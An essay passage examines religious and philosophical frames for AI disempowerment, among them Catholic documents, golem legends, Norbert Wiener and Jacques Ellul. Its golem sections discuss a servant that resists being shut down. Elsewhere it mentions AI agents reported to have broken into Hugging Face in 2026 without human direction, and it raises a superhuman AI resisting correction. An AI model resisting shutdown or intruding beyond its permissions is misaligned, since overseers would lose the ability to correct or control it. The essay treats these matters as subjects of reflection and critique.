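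Leo doesn't put the argument this way, but it follows from what he says, and it counts the lack of understanding as part of the harm. The argument also depends on Leo being right about AI. Someone who thinks a machine could have a conscience will ask why it couldn't also hold the office, and someone who cares mainly about the fish and birds may not mind if no one holds it.

Leo's practical rules protect people better in some cases than in others. In the chapter on war, he forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and requires that investigators be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision. Those rules suit a missile better than they suit the council, which never made a single irreversible decision, since each step looked as though a later council could undo it.

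The council would have done better to follow subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies shouldn't take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Leo says that applying it to AI means protecting communities' ability to make choices and corrections, instead of leaving them to supervise standards that others have already set. Under that principle, the council should have kept enough of its finance office to write a budget without the software, even in years when it didn't need to. That would have been expensive, and some residents would certainly have considered it wasteful.

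### Enslaved to its own work

Sixteen months before the encyclical, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a longer analysis of AI that carries less authority than a pope's own letter. It includes a different account of how people might become subject to something they made, in which they submit willingly.

The argument is that turning to AI for meaning, as some people do when they lose touch with God, is a form of idolatry. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths that don't speak, but AI does speak, or seems to, so it may be more seductive than the old idols were. Yet humans designed it, trained it on human material and keep it running, so people who treat it as something greater than themselves are worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". In the excerpt in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), the footnote to this phrase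 cites a passage by John Paul II on the mere accumulation of goods, so this kind of slavery is older than AI.

*Antiqua et Nova* is close to Ansell's view of idols, which gain power over people who give them their allegiance. Only the idol rules, and it has only the power its worshippers give it. *Magnifica Humanitas* instead describes companies ruling over other people, most of whom had no say.

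In 2025 the Vatican did consider more direct dangers, saying that the risk of AI threatening humanity's survival deserves serious attention but that malicious people misusing AI are the more immediate concern. It briefly raised the worry about displacement, observing that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines, before turning to people who look to AI for fulfillment. Elsewhere it quoted the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine. His objection is a good argument against giving up responsibility, but it assumes that people could still take it back.

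Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, finds the same idolatry at Babel. She reads Leo as saying that the builders acted from fear as well as pride, and he does mention their fear of being scattered. In her account, they wanted to reach heaven without meeting anyone there, so they tried to make a god "small enough to be safer than the True God". She thinks idolaters are not ambitious enough, and that Leo is inviting people to take better risks rather than retreat from technology. The priest in the council's public gallery would agree with her about the fear, since the councillors wanted a budget that would spare them from ever having to choose.

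Sargeant's modern example is a woman who prefers her AI boyfriend to a human one because he goes everywhere with her and she never has to pick up his socks. The woman says she turns him off when she doesn't want to deal with him. Sargeant thinks the woman gives up too much for convenience, and perhaps she does, but she hasn't lost control of anything. The council members have no attachment to their budgeting software, and they would turn it off if the lenders would accept a budget from anyone else.

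## The golem: a made servant that escapes its maker

The golem of Jewish legend is an artificial person, usually made of clay, that a rabbi brings to life with Hebrew letters and the names of God. Unlike an idol or the tower at Babel, it can chop wood, carry water and, in some versions, knock down houses. The first known story of a golem getting out of control appeared some thirteen centuries after the tradition began, but people who compare AI to a golem generally have that later plot in mind, in which someone makes a strong servant and it runs amok.

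### Makers who wanted no servant

The earliest story is in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and quotes Isaiah on how sins separate people from God. Rava then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him, and tells him to return to his dust. In the next lines, two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Friday, use it to produce a calf, and eat the calf.

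Rava's man does no work and threatens nobody. The Talmud gives no reason for making him or getting rid of him. Charles Rubin, in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (The New Atlantis, 2013), suggests that the man's silence shows either that Rava was not perfectly righteous or that he had exaggerated what the righteous can do. The story doesn't use the word "golem", which occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it refers to something unformed.

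Jewish pietists in medieval Germany gave the word "golem" its present meaning in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Sefaria's *The Golem*, a collection of texts in translation, includes their instructions. The maker wears white and works with two or three others. He takes soil from a mountain where no one has ever plowed, kneads it with fresh water, and recites combinations of letters over it limb by limb. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia article by Gershom Scholem and Moshe Idel, no early source mentions any practical benefit from the rite. It was an ecstatic experience for people who had finished a course of study. Its dangers lay in the procedure. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century mystic, warned that anyone who mispronounced a letter would find the matching limb of his own body out of place.

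One medieval golem does talk. In a tale from around the early thirteenth century, the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son in legend, study the Book of Creation for three years and create a man with "The LORD God is truth" written on his forehead. The man uses a knife in his hand to scrape off the first letter of *emet*, the Hebrew for "truth", leaving *met*, "dead".

Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why. The golem answers with a parable about an architect whose work no one could copy. Two men pressed him to teach them his trade, learned it all, then set up on their own and charged less. People stopped honoring the architect and took their commissions to the newcomers. The golem says that God made humans in his image, and now that the golem's two makers have made a man, people will say there is no God but them. He explains how to undo his creation by writing the alphabets backward, and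 they turn him to dust. Jeremiah decides that such matters should be studied but not practiced.

This golem acts on his own initiative to arrange his own destruction. He worries that his makers will overreach by taking God's place, and he does not want to take theirs. This makes the story an odd precedent for a machine uprising.

The parable, which is about eight hundred years old, fits AI better than the story around it does. If humans are the architect and AI systems are the apprentices, the apprentices learn everything from the architect, then charge less, and his customers switch to them. This is close to gradual disempowerment.

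### The word on the forehead

By the fifteenth century German Jews were telling stories of golems that did chores. In 1625 Joseph Delmedigo reported hearing that the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol had made a woman to wait on him. She too stayed under her maker's control. When someone denounced ibn Gabirol to the authorities, he took her apart to show them the wood and hinges.

The first golem to become dangerous belonged to Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583. An anonymous Polish mystic of the mid-seventeenth century knew of it only as a hard worker. But in 1674 Christoph Arnold, a Christian scholar, wrote that the golems of the Polish Jews became a problem as they grew. In his account, the maker writes *emet* on the golem's forehead. The golem starts very small and does the housework, but it grows every day until it is bigger than anyone in the house. Before it gets that big,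 someone has to rub out the first letter of *emet* so that the golem collapses into clay.

Elijah let his golem grow for too long, and he could no longer reach its forehead. He told it to take off his boots, and when it bent down, he erased the letter on its forehead. The clay fell on him and crushed him.

The shutdown fails when the golem grows too tall for the rabbi to reach its forehead. To use invented figures, if the forehead is one meter off the ground on the first day and rises three centimeters a day, a rabbi who can reach 2.2 meters can stop the golem on any of the first forty-one days. On the forty-second day the forehead is three centimeters too high, though the golem is as obedient as before and erasing the letter would still work.

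The rabbi presumably knew the rule, since Arnold treats it as common practice. But a bigger golem does more work, so the benefit of keeping it another day is greatest when the delay is most dangerous. When Jacob Grimm printed the story in 1808, he attributed the golem's height to carelessness. It could also have resulted from a series of decisions to keep the golem for housework, each of which seemed sensible.

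Once the golem is out of reach, the rabbi can stop it only with its help. Ordering it to remove his boots is a clever way to get that help, but it works only because the golem obeys without seeing why he wants it to bend. A servant that understood the order and preferred to carry on would refuse. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century descendant of Elijah, told a version in which the rabbi feared that the golem would destroy the world, and it injured his face as he removed the holy name. Of the older versions, Emden's comes closest to describing a servant that resists shutdown.

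In Arnold's version, the rabbi succeeds in shutting down the golem, and its falling clay kills him. The golem's growth had put its forehead out of his reach and had also increased the weight of clay that would fall. A ladder would have helped him reach the forehead, but it would not have made the collapse any safer. The council with the budgeting software could always reach its off switch, since it could cancel the contract at any time, but canceling would have cost far more in the sixth year than in the first.

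The comparison has limits. The golem grows by itself at a steady rate, and everyone in the house can see how tall it is. AI systems take on more of a society's work because people keep giving it to them, and no one can directly see how much of that work they now do.

### How the golem reached Prague

The best-known golem is the one attributed to Judah Loew, the rabbi of Prague who died in 1609, but the legend probably arose after his death. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, finds no mention of it in Loew's writings, on his epitaph, or in any Hebrew book from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. In 1780 Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a scholar born in Prague, listed famous golems in a sermon and included Elijah's but not Loew's. The earliest evidence of the legend about Loew dates from the 1830s. Scholem thought the legend passed from Elijah to Loew in the second half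 of the eighteenth century. That is possible if people told it for decades before anyone printed it, but Weil's omission of Loew counts against an early date.

In the version that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, the golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. Loew keeps it alive with a *shem*, a holy name, in its mouth, and takes the shem out every Friday so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets. The golem tears down houses, throws rocks and uproots trees. By the time people alert Loew, the Sabbath has begun, and Jewish law forbids creating or destroying on that day. But the service that counts is the one at the city's oldest synagogue, which has not yet started, so Loew has just enough time to pull out the shem. The golem crumbles, and he never makes another.

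Loew can reach the golem's mouth to stop it, but he may not be allowed to. A technicality about the timing of a service lets him save Prague. In a hypothetical modern equivalent, engineers know how to stop a system while lawyers argue over whether a contract permits it.

Loew's Friday routine has a religious purpose, but it is also the best safety practice in the tradition, and neither Elijah nor the council had one like it. Each week Loew checks that he can still turn the golem off, and his household spends a day without it.

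In 1909 Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a golem story with a different plot from Weisel's, claiming it was an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. The hoax was very popular. In it Loew makes the golem to protect Jews from the blood libel, the false charge that they murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Leiman points out that Rosenberg's golem never kills anyone, and Rubin finds only a hint of an escape. Rubin attributes the runaway golem of modern culture partly to a 1920 film by Paul Wegener and a 1921 play by H. Leivick.

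### Norbert Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is the usual starting point for comparing golems with computers, though he hardly mentions the golem in it. He calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague on the last page, but his argument relies on other stories, above all "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs.

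In that story a couple acquire a dried paw that grants wishes and ask it for £200. A man comes from the factory where their son works to say that their son has been killed in an accident and that the company would like to offer them £200. They wish their son back, hear knocking at the door in the dark, and use their last wish to make whatever is there go away.

Wiener thought that machines which learn would be "similarly literal-minded". Someone who sets a machine to win a war game will get victory as the rules define it, even if his own side is exterminated, unless he remembered to include its survival in the definition. Wiener could not rule out that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering such machines to decide when to launch their nuclear weapons.

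He explained that people usually get what they want by stages, comparing each result with what they had hoped for and turning back if it looks wrong. If that comparison happens inside a machine that no one can inspect until it has finished, they lose the chance to turn back. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking control. He also doubted that fail-safe devices were enough, because engineers design them for dangers they already understand. The word on the Chelm golem's forehead is a fail-safe of this kind, because whoever put it there foresaw the need to stop the golem but did not allow for its height.

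Wiener's account of why people want such machines has lasted best. He describes the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with human unreliability and delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. One of this person's motives is to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device that he can't fully understand but presumes to be objective. Wiener compares this to putting blank cartridges among the live ones for a firing squad. This report calls that abdication, and the term describes the council well.

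Other parts are out of date. Wiener thought that computers would have to reject the material of poems, novels and paintings as formless, but they now produce all three. A model in 2026 would generally understand that a man who asks for £200 also wants his son to live. But a model that understands what people want may still not do it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not lack intelligence.

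The golems in these stories also don't do harm by following instructions too literally. Elijah's golem does the housework and takes off the boots exactly as he intends, and Loew's goes wild when nobody has given it an order. Wiener's warning about literal obedience is a good one, but the monkey's paw illustrates it and the golem stories don't.

### Golem Aleph and later comparisons

A year after Wiener's book, Scholem also compared the computer to the golem, with more knowledge of golems and less alarm. When he heard that the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, had a new computer, he proposed naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem One. Chaim Pekeris, who ran the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name. Scholem spoke at the dedication on 17 June 1965, and *The Maharal's Robot*, from the National Library of Israel, quotes from his speech.

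Much of what Scholem said was a joke. He said the old golem needed the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet while the new one used only zero and one, a simplification he thought the old kabbalists (Jewish mystics) would have welcomed. He complained that the institute had never funded his proposed department of demonology and magic, preferring applied mathematics "and its sinister possibilities". He ended by asking the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

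Two of his contrasts deserve more weight than he gave them. He noted that the golem of legend grew, whereas computers would shrink. The components did shrink, but people then filled buildings with them, so the Chelm golem's problem of size returned in a different form. He also doubted that Loew's golem could correct its mistakes, and congratulated the computer's makers because theirs could learn. But a golem that could learn might have seen through Elijah's trick with the boots, which was how he stopped it.

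Recent writers mostly use the legend to explain AI to Jewish readers. A columnist in Jewish Link (2025) joked that Rava's man stayed silent because Rava hadn't built in a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, in the Atlanta Jewish Times, presents a golem without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, and raises the question of whether people could turn AI off as Loew did his golem. Michael Rosen's book *Like Silicon from Clay* (2025) discusses what ancient Jewish wisdom can teach people about AI.

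Byron Sherwin, a rabbi whose *Golems Among Us* (2004) is mostly about biotechnology, extended the term "golem" to corporations and the modern state. The law can create and dissolve a corporation with words, as a rabbi can a golem. Rubin, reviewing the book, complains that it is often hard to tell whether Sherwin draws his conclusions from the legend or reads them into it. The same complaint applies to most uses of the golem for AI, because the legend has so many versions that a writer can find one to suit nearly any opinion.

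### A servant that gives no orders

The golem is a poor model of displacement because no one ever obeys it. In Arnold's account it frightens the household, and in Weisel's it wrecks part of Prague, but neither golem makes decisions for anyone. In both, the owner loses control of a servant, and if he survives, he is as much in charge as before once it turns back to clay. Sherwin's corporations come closer to ruling because they tell people what to do, but that makes them rather unlike a clay servant.

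Several Jewish sources hold that a golem can't speak because it has no intellectual soul, though others disagree. Such a golem couldn't advise or persuade people, or draft a budget. The serpent in Eden could persuade, but humans didn't make it, so neither story describes something that is both human-made and persuasive, as AI is.

Zeira's test also fails for AI that speaks fluently. He spoke to a stranger, got no reply, and knew at once that it was artificial, but a chatbot would have answered him. Anyone who still thinks that speech requires a soul must now either accept that chatbots have one or find another test.

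Jewish sources are also fairly relaxed about making golems, so the legend is hard to use as an argument for a prohibition. Nobody in the Talmud rebukes Rava for making a man. Tzvi Ashkenazi, Emden's father, wrote about the golem made by his ancestor Elijah without suggesting that Elijah had done wrong. He asked whether a golem could count toward the ten men required for certain prayers. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so a righteous man's handiwork might count as his offspring. However, Zeira had destroyed the man Rava made. Ashkenazi didn't think this was murder, because no woman had given birth to the man, but he thought Zeira would have spared him if he could have made up the ten. He concluded that a golem doesn't count.

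His reasoning implies that the maker has a right to switch the golem off, but he also assumes that people don't scrap a useful golem, a natural assumption that Elijah may have shared. Gershon Hanokh Leiner, a nineteenth-century rabbi, was less sure of the golem's status. He argued that a maker without flaws could produce a full human being, and switching that off would be much harder to defend.

Sherwin holds that inventing things is not only permitted but part of the dominion that Genesis gives humans, because God left the world for them to complete as his partners in creation. Rubin found that the Talmudic passage behind the phrase (Shabbat 10a) is about judges. A judge who gives a completely true judgment, even if he sits for only an hour, is as if he had become God's partner in creation. If that is the model, people lose nothing that matters by having a golem carry water, but they would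 lose something that matters by handing over judging, which they now ask AI to do.

### Whose fault the rampage is

A defender of the legend could answer that golem stories are about the maker's duty, not the servant's ambitions, since the golem has none. Elijah's golem keeps growing, as golems do, and Elijah fails to stop it in time. Loew's runs wild the one week he forgets the shem. Rubin takes roughly this view when he writes that keeping golems under control "means first keeping ourselves under control". He adds that the older tradition left golem-making to people of exceptional piety and learning, and that nobody applies such a standard to engineers.

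This is a good defense. Like the council's second member, it places the fault with people who had a duty of oversight and let it lapse. It also explains why a golem can be lawful and still end in disaster. Sherwin describes the duty as knowing when to stop, and one of his signs that it is time to stop is that our creatures end up as our masters. Rubin would prefer to stop well before that.

But the defense assumes that a careful maker could have kept control, which is true in the stories because one man, such as Elijah, makes a single golem, owns it and knows which letter to erase. With AI, one company trains the model, others build it into their products, and thousands of offices come to depend on it. Each may handle its own part responsibly while no one is responsible for how powerful the whole system becomes. And if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall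 the copies.

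## Jacques Ellul: technique as a system that no one governs

Jacques Ellul (1912-1994), a French law professor, sociologist and lay Protestant theologian, thought that people in modern society are ruled by their own methods. When a golem runs wild, its owner can be blamed, but Ellul thought no one could be blamed for what had gone wrong in modern society, because nobody is in charge of the methods, including those who profit from them.

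After World War II, Ellul sat on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year and came away convinced that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy. Samuel Matlack tells the story in *Confronting the Technological Society*, a New Atlantis essay on the book that made Ellul famous.

### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's *La Technique* appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. The English title is misleading, because machines are only part of the subject. In the ordinary sense, a technique is any consistent method of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Ellul uses "technique" in the singular for all the methods, in any area of life, that people have developed by reason and made as efficient as possible for their time. These include assembly lines, standardized tests, advertising and police work.

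People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought that their place in life changed around 1800. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that people in earlier societies used a few methods for a few purposes, rarely tried to perfect them, and seldom learned of anyone else's. They could fit a method to the life they wanted to lead. After several conditions happened to coincide, including a growing population, a suitable economy and a society flexible enough to reorganize, people mostly fitted their lives to the methods instead.

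A later essay in The New Atlantis borrows an example from the food journalist Michael Pollan. During the lockdowns of 2020, an American farmer killed thousands of hens while supermarkets were running short of eggs. His eggs went into a liquid product for places like school cafeterias, and he lacked the equipment to grade and pack them for shops and the contracts to sell them there. No one had planned this outcome, and each link in the supply chain was efficient.

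### How methods come to rule

Ellul lists several characteristics of modern technique that together, he thinks, put it beyond anyone's control.

The first is *automatism*. Once people compare methods by efficiency, the most efficient one is adopted without anybody choosing it, much as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. If a software company finds that an AI model is faster and cheaper than its junior programmers, there is nothing left to decide, and a manager who keeps the programmers anyway will have to justify it. Heystee points out that the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, expects this logic to drive AI development even where it compromises safety.

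Ellul uses the term *self-augmentation* for the way each new method creates problems that only further methods can solve. In Heystee's example, engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier technology had accumulated more data than people could go through. Language models have since added a great deal of text to that data, and people now use language models to read it.

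*Monism* is the translator's approximate word for the way techniques form a whole, so that people can't keep the good parts and leave the rest. An AI model that can find weaknesses in software for the owners to repair can also find them for a thief. Ellul's own example was atomic research, which he thought had to produce the bomb before it could produce power stations. The example is weaker than he supposed, because the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, although its builders were working toward a bomb.

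*Universalism* means that technique spreads to every country and every activity. Governments that disagree about most things compete to build the same kind of computing power, and illustrators with no interest in software now compete with image generators.

*Autonomy* is the sum of the other characteristics. Economic and political decisions follow from what is technically possible, although people suppose the reverse. Moral objections to an efficient method also carry no weight until someone restates them as a loss of efficiency. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which adjust to each user's behavior to keep people on a platform and often favor extreme material as a result. A complaint that the material is false does not address the number that the algorithm maximizes.

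But a company chose that number because attention brings in advertising revenue. Elwell concedes that Ellul plays down such interests. The Allied armies of the Second World War wanted computers for artillery calculations, and the US Department of Defense paid for the network that became the internet. If these cases are typical, companies and governments have always owned and funded technique.

Leo XIV's "technocratic paradigm" sounds much like Ellul's technique, but Leo blames the companies that control AI. According to Religion & Liberty's *Jacques Ellul and the Idols of Transhumanism*, Ellul thought that a technological society no longer has a controlling elite, since technology determines the people at the top as much as everyone else. Both could be right about the same company, since its executives may grow very rich from a race they cannot leave.

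Ellul often writes as if technique had wishes, as when he says it "tolerates no judgment from without". Heystee warns against taking this literally, because technique exists only in what people and their machines do.

### The garden and the city

Ellul leaves his faith out of *The Technological Society*. He wrote about thirty books of sociology and about as many of theology, and he meant readers to set the two groups against each other. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, sums up the theology in two principles: people developed technique to do without God, and Christians should therefore stop treating it as sacred.

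Ellul denied that technique had any place in what God gave humans before the Fall, whereas the 2019 evangelical statement counted technology as part of creation and Rabbi Sherwin counted invention as part of dominion. In the Christian magazine Comment, the political scientist David Koyzis describes the argument Ellul made in his 1960 essay "Technique and the Opening Chapters of Genesis". Ellul held that Eden was already perfect, so Adam and Eve had nothing to develop, and God called them to live in it freely. In his account, necessity began only after they disobeyed, and with it came tools, laws and institutions for coping with what was left.

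Ellul, then, saw the human role in Eden as loving rather than managing. *Living Soil Anthropology and Ethics* (2022) quotes his description of people as "the consciousness capable of loving in and for creation". A superhuman AI could take over managing the whole planet without affecting that role, unless it could love creation too. It would displace humans only from the kind of rule they have exercised since Eden, which Ellul considered a poor substitute.

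Koyzis objects that Eden had at least one law, the command about the tree, so freedom there can't have meant the absence of rules. He also objects that Ellul allows that the early chapters of Genesis may be myth, which leaves Ellul free to imagine Eden as he likes. And if the original creation is out of reach, Koyzis argues, Christians can't hope to restore work or politics to what God intended. Koyzis thinks that even sinless people would need some authority to coordinate them, because a bicycle workshop without one would make too many frames for its wheels. Genesis 2:15 is also a difficulty for Ellul, because God puts the man in the garden to work it and look after it, and it is hard to picture anyone working a garden with no method.

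Ellul's *The Meaning of the City* (1970) takes up the story after Eden. After Cain murders his brother Abel, God condemns him to wander the earth but puts a mark on him as protection. Cain doesn't trust the mark. He goes to Nod, a name that means "wandering", builds the first city there, and names it after his son Enoch. *Ellul's City in Scripture and Poetry* (2018) quotes Ellul's judgment that Cain "substituted his own security for God's".

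Cain's remedies fail, and he keeps trying. Gaskin (2023), in *After Babel, the Horizontal War*, connects Ellul's remark that each remedy "sinks him even deeper in woe" with the self-augmentation of technique, in which every solution creates the next problem. Ellul's Cain knows that God has given him dominion over creation, and he uses it to make creation serve his revolt. He still rules, but no longer as God's vice-regent, and Plough's *Tech Cities of the Bible* describes him as "a king under no other authority".

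The city then comes to rule the people in it. Ellul takes the name of Resen, another city in Genesis, to mean "bridle", and Gaskin extends the image to the residents, who wear the city's yoke. Patheos' *The Meaning of the City* (2019) compares Ellul's city to an ancient form of artificial intelligence, an autonomous system made up of many agents. The same article criticizes him for seeing the city as nothing but a curse, which is a fair objection because people also moved to cities for medical care.

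### Why better technique would not free anyone

Ellul thought a better technology could not free people who dislike the effects of an existing one, even though most of them want it. His reason was partly that the remedy would be another method with its own problems. The city council could buy a second AI system to explain the budgets written by the first. The council might then reopen the pool, but it would depend on two systems that no one at city hall understood.

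His other reason is theological. People look to technique for the security that Cain wanted from his city, so the better it works, the more reason they have to rely on it. In *The New Demons*, Ellul wrote that "the sacred transferred onto technique", rather than technique itself, subjugates people. As Rognon explains it, technique stripped the world of its sacredness, and people, who still needed something to believe in, came to revere technique instead. They serve it while thinking they are its masters, which this report counts as abdication.

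Ellul's alternative is "non-power", which means being able to do something and choosing not to. His model is Jesus, who did not call on legions of angels when soldiers came to arrest him. Rognon gives everyday examples, such as driving more slowly than the car allows and refusing to compete at work. Non-power contradicts what Ellul's followers call Gabor's law (after the physicist Dennis Gabor), the idea that people will do whatever is technically possible.

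A company that practiced non-power would decline to train a superhuman model that it knew how to train. Its reasons would matter. Ellul criticized activists who defend nonviolence by pointing to Gandhi's success, because people who value nonviolence for its results will turn to violence when the results disappoint them. By the same reasoning, a company that paused because of a risk calculation would start again when its estimate of the risk fell. The point is shrewd, but people whom the model might have harmed would presumably welcome a pause made for any reason.

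Ellul didn't quite keep to his own standard. He admitted that non-power is not efficient and said this was exactly why it challenged the technical system. But he also wrote that only non-power "has a chance to save the world", which is a claim about results.

### Is technology already out of control?

Heystee's article in *Analecta Hermeneutica* uses Ellul's sociology to criticize the Center for AI Safety and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that an AI far more capable than humans might escape their control. Heystee replies that technology has already escaped human control. By "out-of-control" he means acting against human interests or purposes, with no obvious possibility of being brought back in line with them. He avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy. Schools train accountants, doctors and factory workers to work efficiently. Most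 of them do so willingly, and they learn to want what an efficient society can supply.

He thinks that Bostrom and the center make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might go wrong, when the drive for efficiency runs through all of society and cannot be switched off. They assume that people can still steer the development of AI, although calls for a pause have no effect on the social forces behind it. And they place the danger in the future, which reassures everyone that humans are in control now.

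The second point is strong, but the argument doesn't show that the present system works against people's interests, which is the other half of Heystee's definition. Ellul may be right that nobody chose the system and that nobody can easily change it. But nobody chose the whole arrangement of sewers, vaccines and fertilizer that keeps most children alive either, and few parents would say that it frustrates their purposes. Ellul could answer that technique has shaped what the parents want, but then people's satisfaction with modern life could never count as evidence that it serves them.

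Calling everything out of control also hides differences of degree. The council could still have canceled its software, at a price, but people might be unable to cancel a superhuman AI that resisted correction. Heystee does not dismiss the danger of a rogue AI, and he defers to the experts on how likely it is. He wants to keep warnings about the future from distracting people from the present. That aim is reasonable, and Bostrom could accept it without changing his own views.

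### When the system acquires agents

Heystee wrote in 2023 that no particular machine had yet defied humans in a significant way. That became harder to maintain in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The writer Azaïs also draws on Ellul and, according to Ill Will's *End of Technics*, treats artificial general intelligence as a myth that hides what computing really does, which is to make people behave like machines. The break-in is awkward for this view because no human directed its steps, though people may well be growing more like machines.

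Ellul's technique has no will, so it depends on people to carry it out, and they can stop. He allowed that if enough individuals took a stand, they might change the direction of society in ways that no one could foresee. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. If AI agents did the work, the system would carry on even if everyone refused to take part. This possibility is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, and it makes the outlook bleaker than Ellul's own.

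Those agents might simply find the most efficient method, as human technicians did before them, but without tiring. They might also have goals that nobody intended. In Bostrom's example, an AI assigned to make paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory, sacrificing the people on it. A society that had pursued efficiency without asking what it was for would then be serving the AI's goal.

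Ellul's theory has little room for an AI usurper, because it describes people as living under a system that no one governs. It does help explain why such an AI might meet little resistance. People who have deferred for generations to whatever performs best by measurement would not be in the habit of refusing a system that outperformed everything before it. Unlike technique, though, such an AI would be a particular thing that someone could try to switch off.

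### Could anything count against Ellul?

Critics have called Ellul a determinist since the book came out in English. The historian Christopher Lasch complained of "technological determinism" in 1970. A sociology professor whom Matlack quotes objected instead that nobody could falsify the thesis because it was largely true by definition. If technique includes every efficient method, and every surviving local custom is something technique hasn't reached yet, it is hard to say what evidence against Ellul would look like.

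Ellul's claim that no one governs technique can be tested against technologies that people have stopped or restricted. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which seems like a clear victory for political judgment. Ellul could also have cited the case to support his claim, because manufacturers replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut them as well.

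Germany is harder to explain with Ellul's theory. In April 2023 it closed its last three nuclear power stations, which were in working order, soon after the war in Ukraine had sharply raised gas prices. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and their politicians ended it for reasons that had little to do with efficiency.

Human cloning is an even harder case for Gabor's law, the claim that people will do whatever they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Many countries then banned cloning people, and thirty years later no one has produced a credible case of a cloned child. But the law has no deadline, so a believer can always reply that someone will do it eventually.

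Ellul rejected the charge of fatalism. He wrote that he was describing a probability, which events might prove false, and that things would go as he described only if people failed to assert themselves. The later essay in The New Atlantis compares his book to the rules of a game that society is playing, which individuals may or may not follow. This clears him of determinism but makes his theory even harder to refute, because it counts every technology that people don't stop as confirmation and can explain any that they do stop as people asserting themselves.

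A weaker, more easily tested version of the thesis is that restrictions last where the forbidden technology offers little commercial or military advantage, and tend to fail where it offers a lot. Cloning children offers almost no such advantage, so the ban on it has been easy to keep. Nuclear power was more valuable to Germany, but after Germany gave it up, its neighbors went on using it and could sell Germany electricity. Superhuman AI would offer enormous commercial and military advantages. So the counterexamples refute the claim that nothing escapes technique, but they give only limited reason to hope that AI can be restricted.

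Some of Ellul's defenders say he exaggerated on purpose. John Wilkinson, who translated the book, thought Ellul pushed everything to absurdity for the sake of clarity. Matlack has some sympathy for this reading, because claims such as that jazz enslaves people are "rotten sociology" if taken literally. The later New Atlantis essay rejects it, arguing that Ellul was neither a polemicist nor a poet. Matlack admits that readers often can't tell whether Ellul is describing society or extrapolating from it, and suspects this is the book's worst fault.

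Others reply that the critics have read Ellul's sociology but not his theology. He believed that a system that includes every human activity can be opposed only from outside, and that only God is outside it. His hope came from his theology, so readers who don't share his faith are left with only his pessimistic sociology.

Ellul's life was less gloomy than his sociology. After the Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, he grew potatoes near the line between occupied France and the free zone, and supplied forged identity cards to people who needed to cross it. An essay in The New Atlantis cites this as an example of hope rather than optimism, because Ellul had no plan for defeating the Nazis. The essay concedes that defeating them probably still required the invasion of Normandy, which depended on technique more heavily than almost any other event in history.

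## Principalities and powers: AI-run institutions as rulers

Ellul thought that technique rules people although nobody directs it. Several Christian thinkers of his time reached a similar view of states, companies and welfare departments, but they started from the New Testament. It warns of "principalities and powers" that hold people captive, and many modern theologians take these powers to include the institutions and systems that rule people. Now that AI agents can do much of an institution's work, some writers also apply the phrase to these agents.

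### Rulers in heaven and on earth

The letter to the Ephesians tells Christians that they are fighting rulers, authorities and "the cosmic powers of this present darkness" rather than flesh and blood (6:12). Colossians lists thrones, dominions, rulers and powers among the things, visible and invisible, that God created through Christ and for him (1:16). In the next chapter, God disarms them at the cross and parades them like prisoners in a Roman triumph (2:15). So the powers were created good, and God has defeated them, but they still exist.

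Some of the vocabulary was ordinary. According to the Theology of Work Project's *Principalities and Powers*, the "authorities" are people with the right to decide for others, usually because they hold an office, and the word covers a Roman governor in Romans 13:1. Other phrases in the letters seem to refer to heaven.

The idea of heavenly rulers over earthly nations is older than Paul. In the standard Hebrew text of Deuteronomy 32:8, God fixes the borders of the peoples by the number of the sons of Israel. A Dead Sea Scroll has "sons of God" instead, and the ancient Greek translation has angels, which suggests that each nation got its own heavenly ruler. In Daniel 10, a heavenly messenger arrives three weeks late because the "prince of the kingdom of Persia" held him up until the angel Michael came to help.

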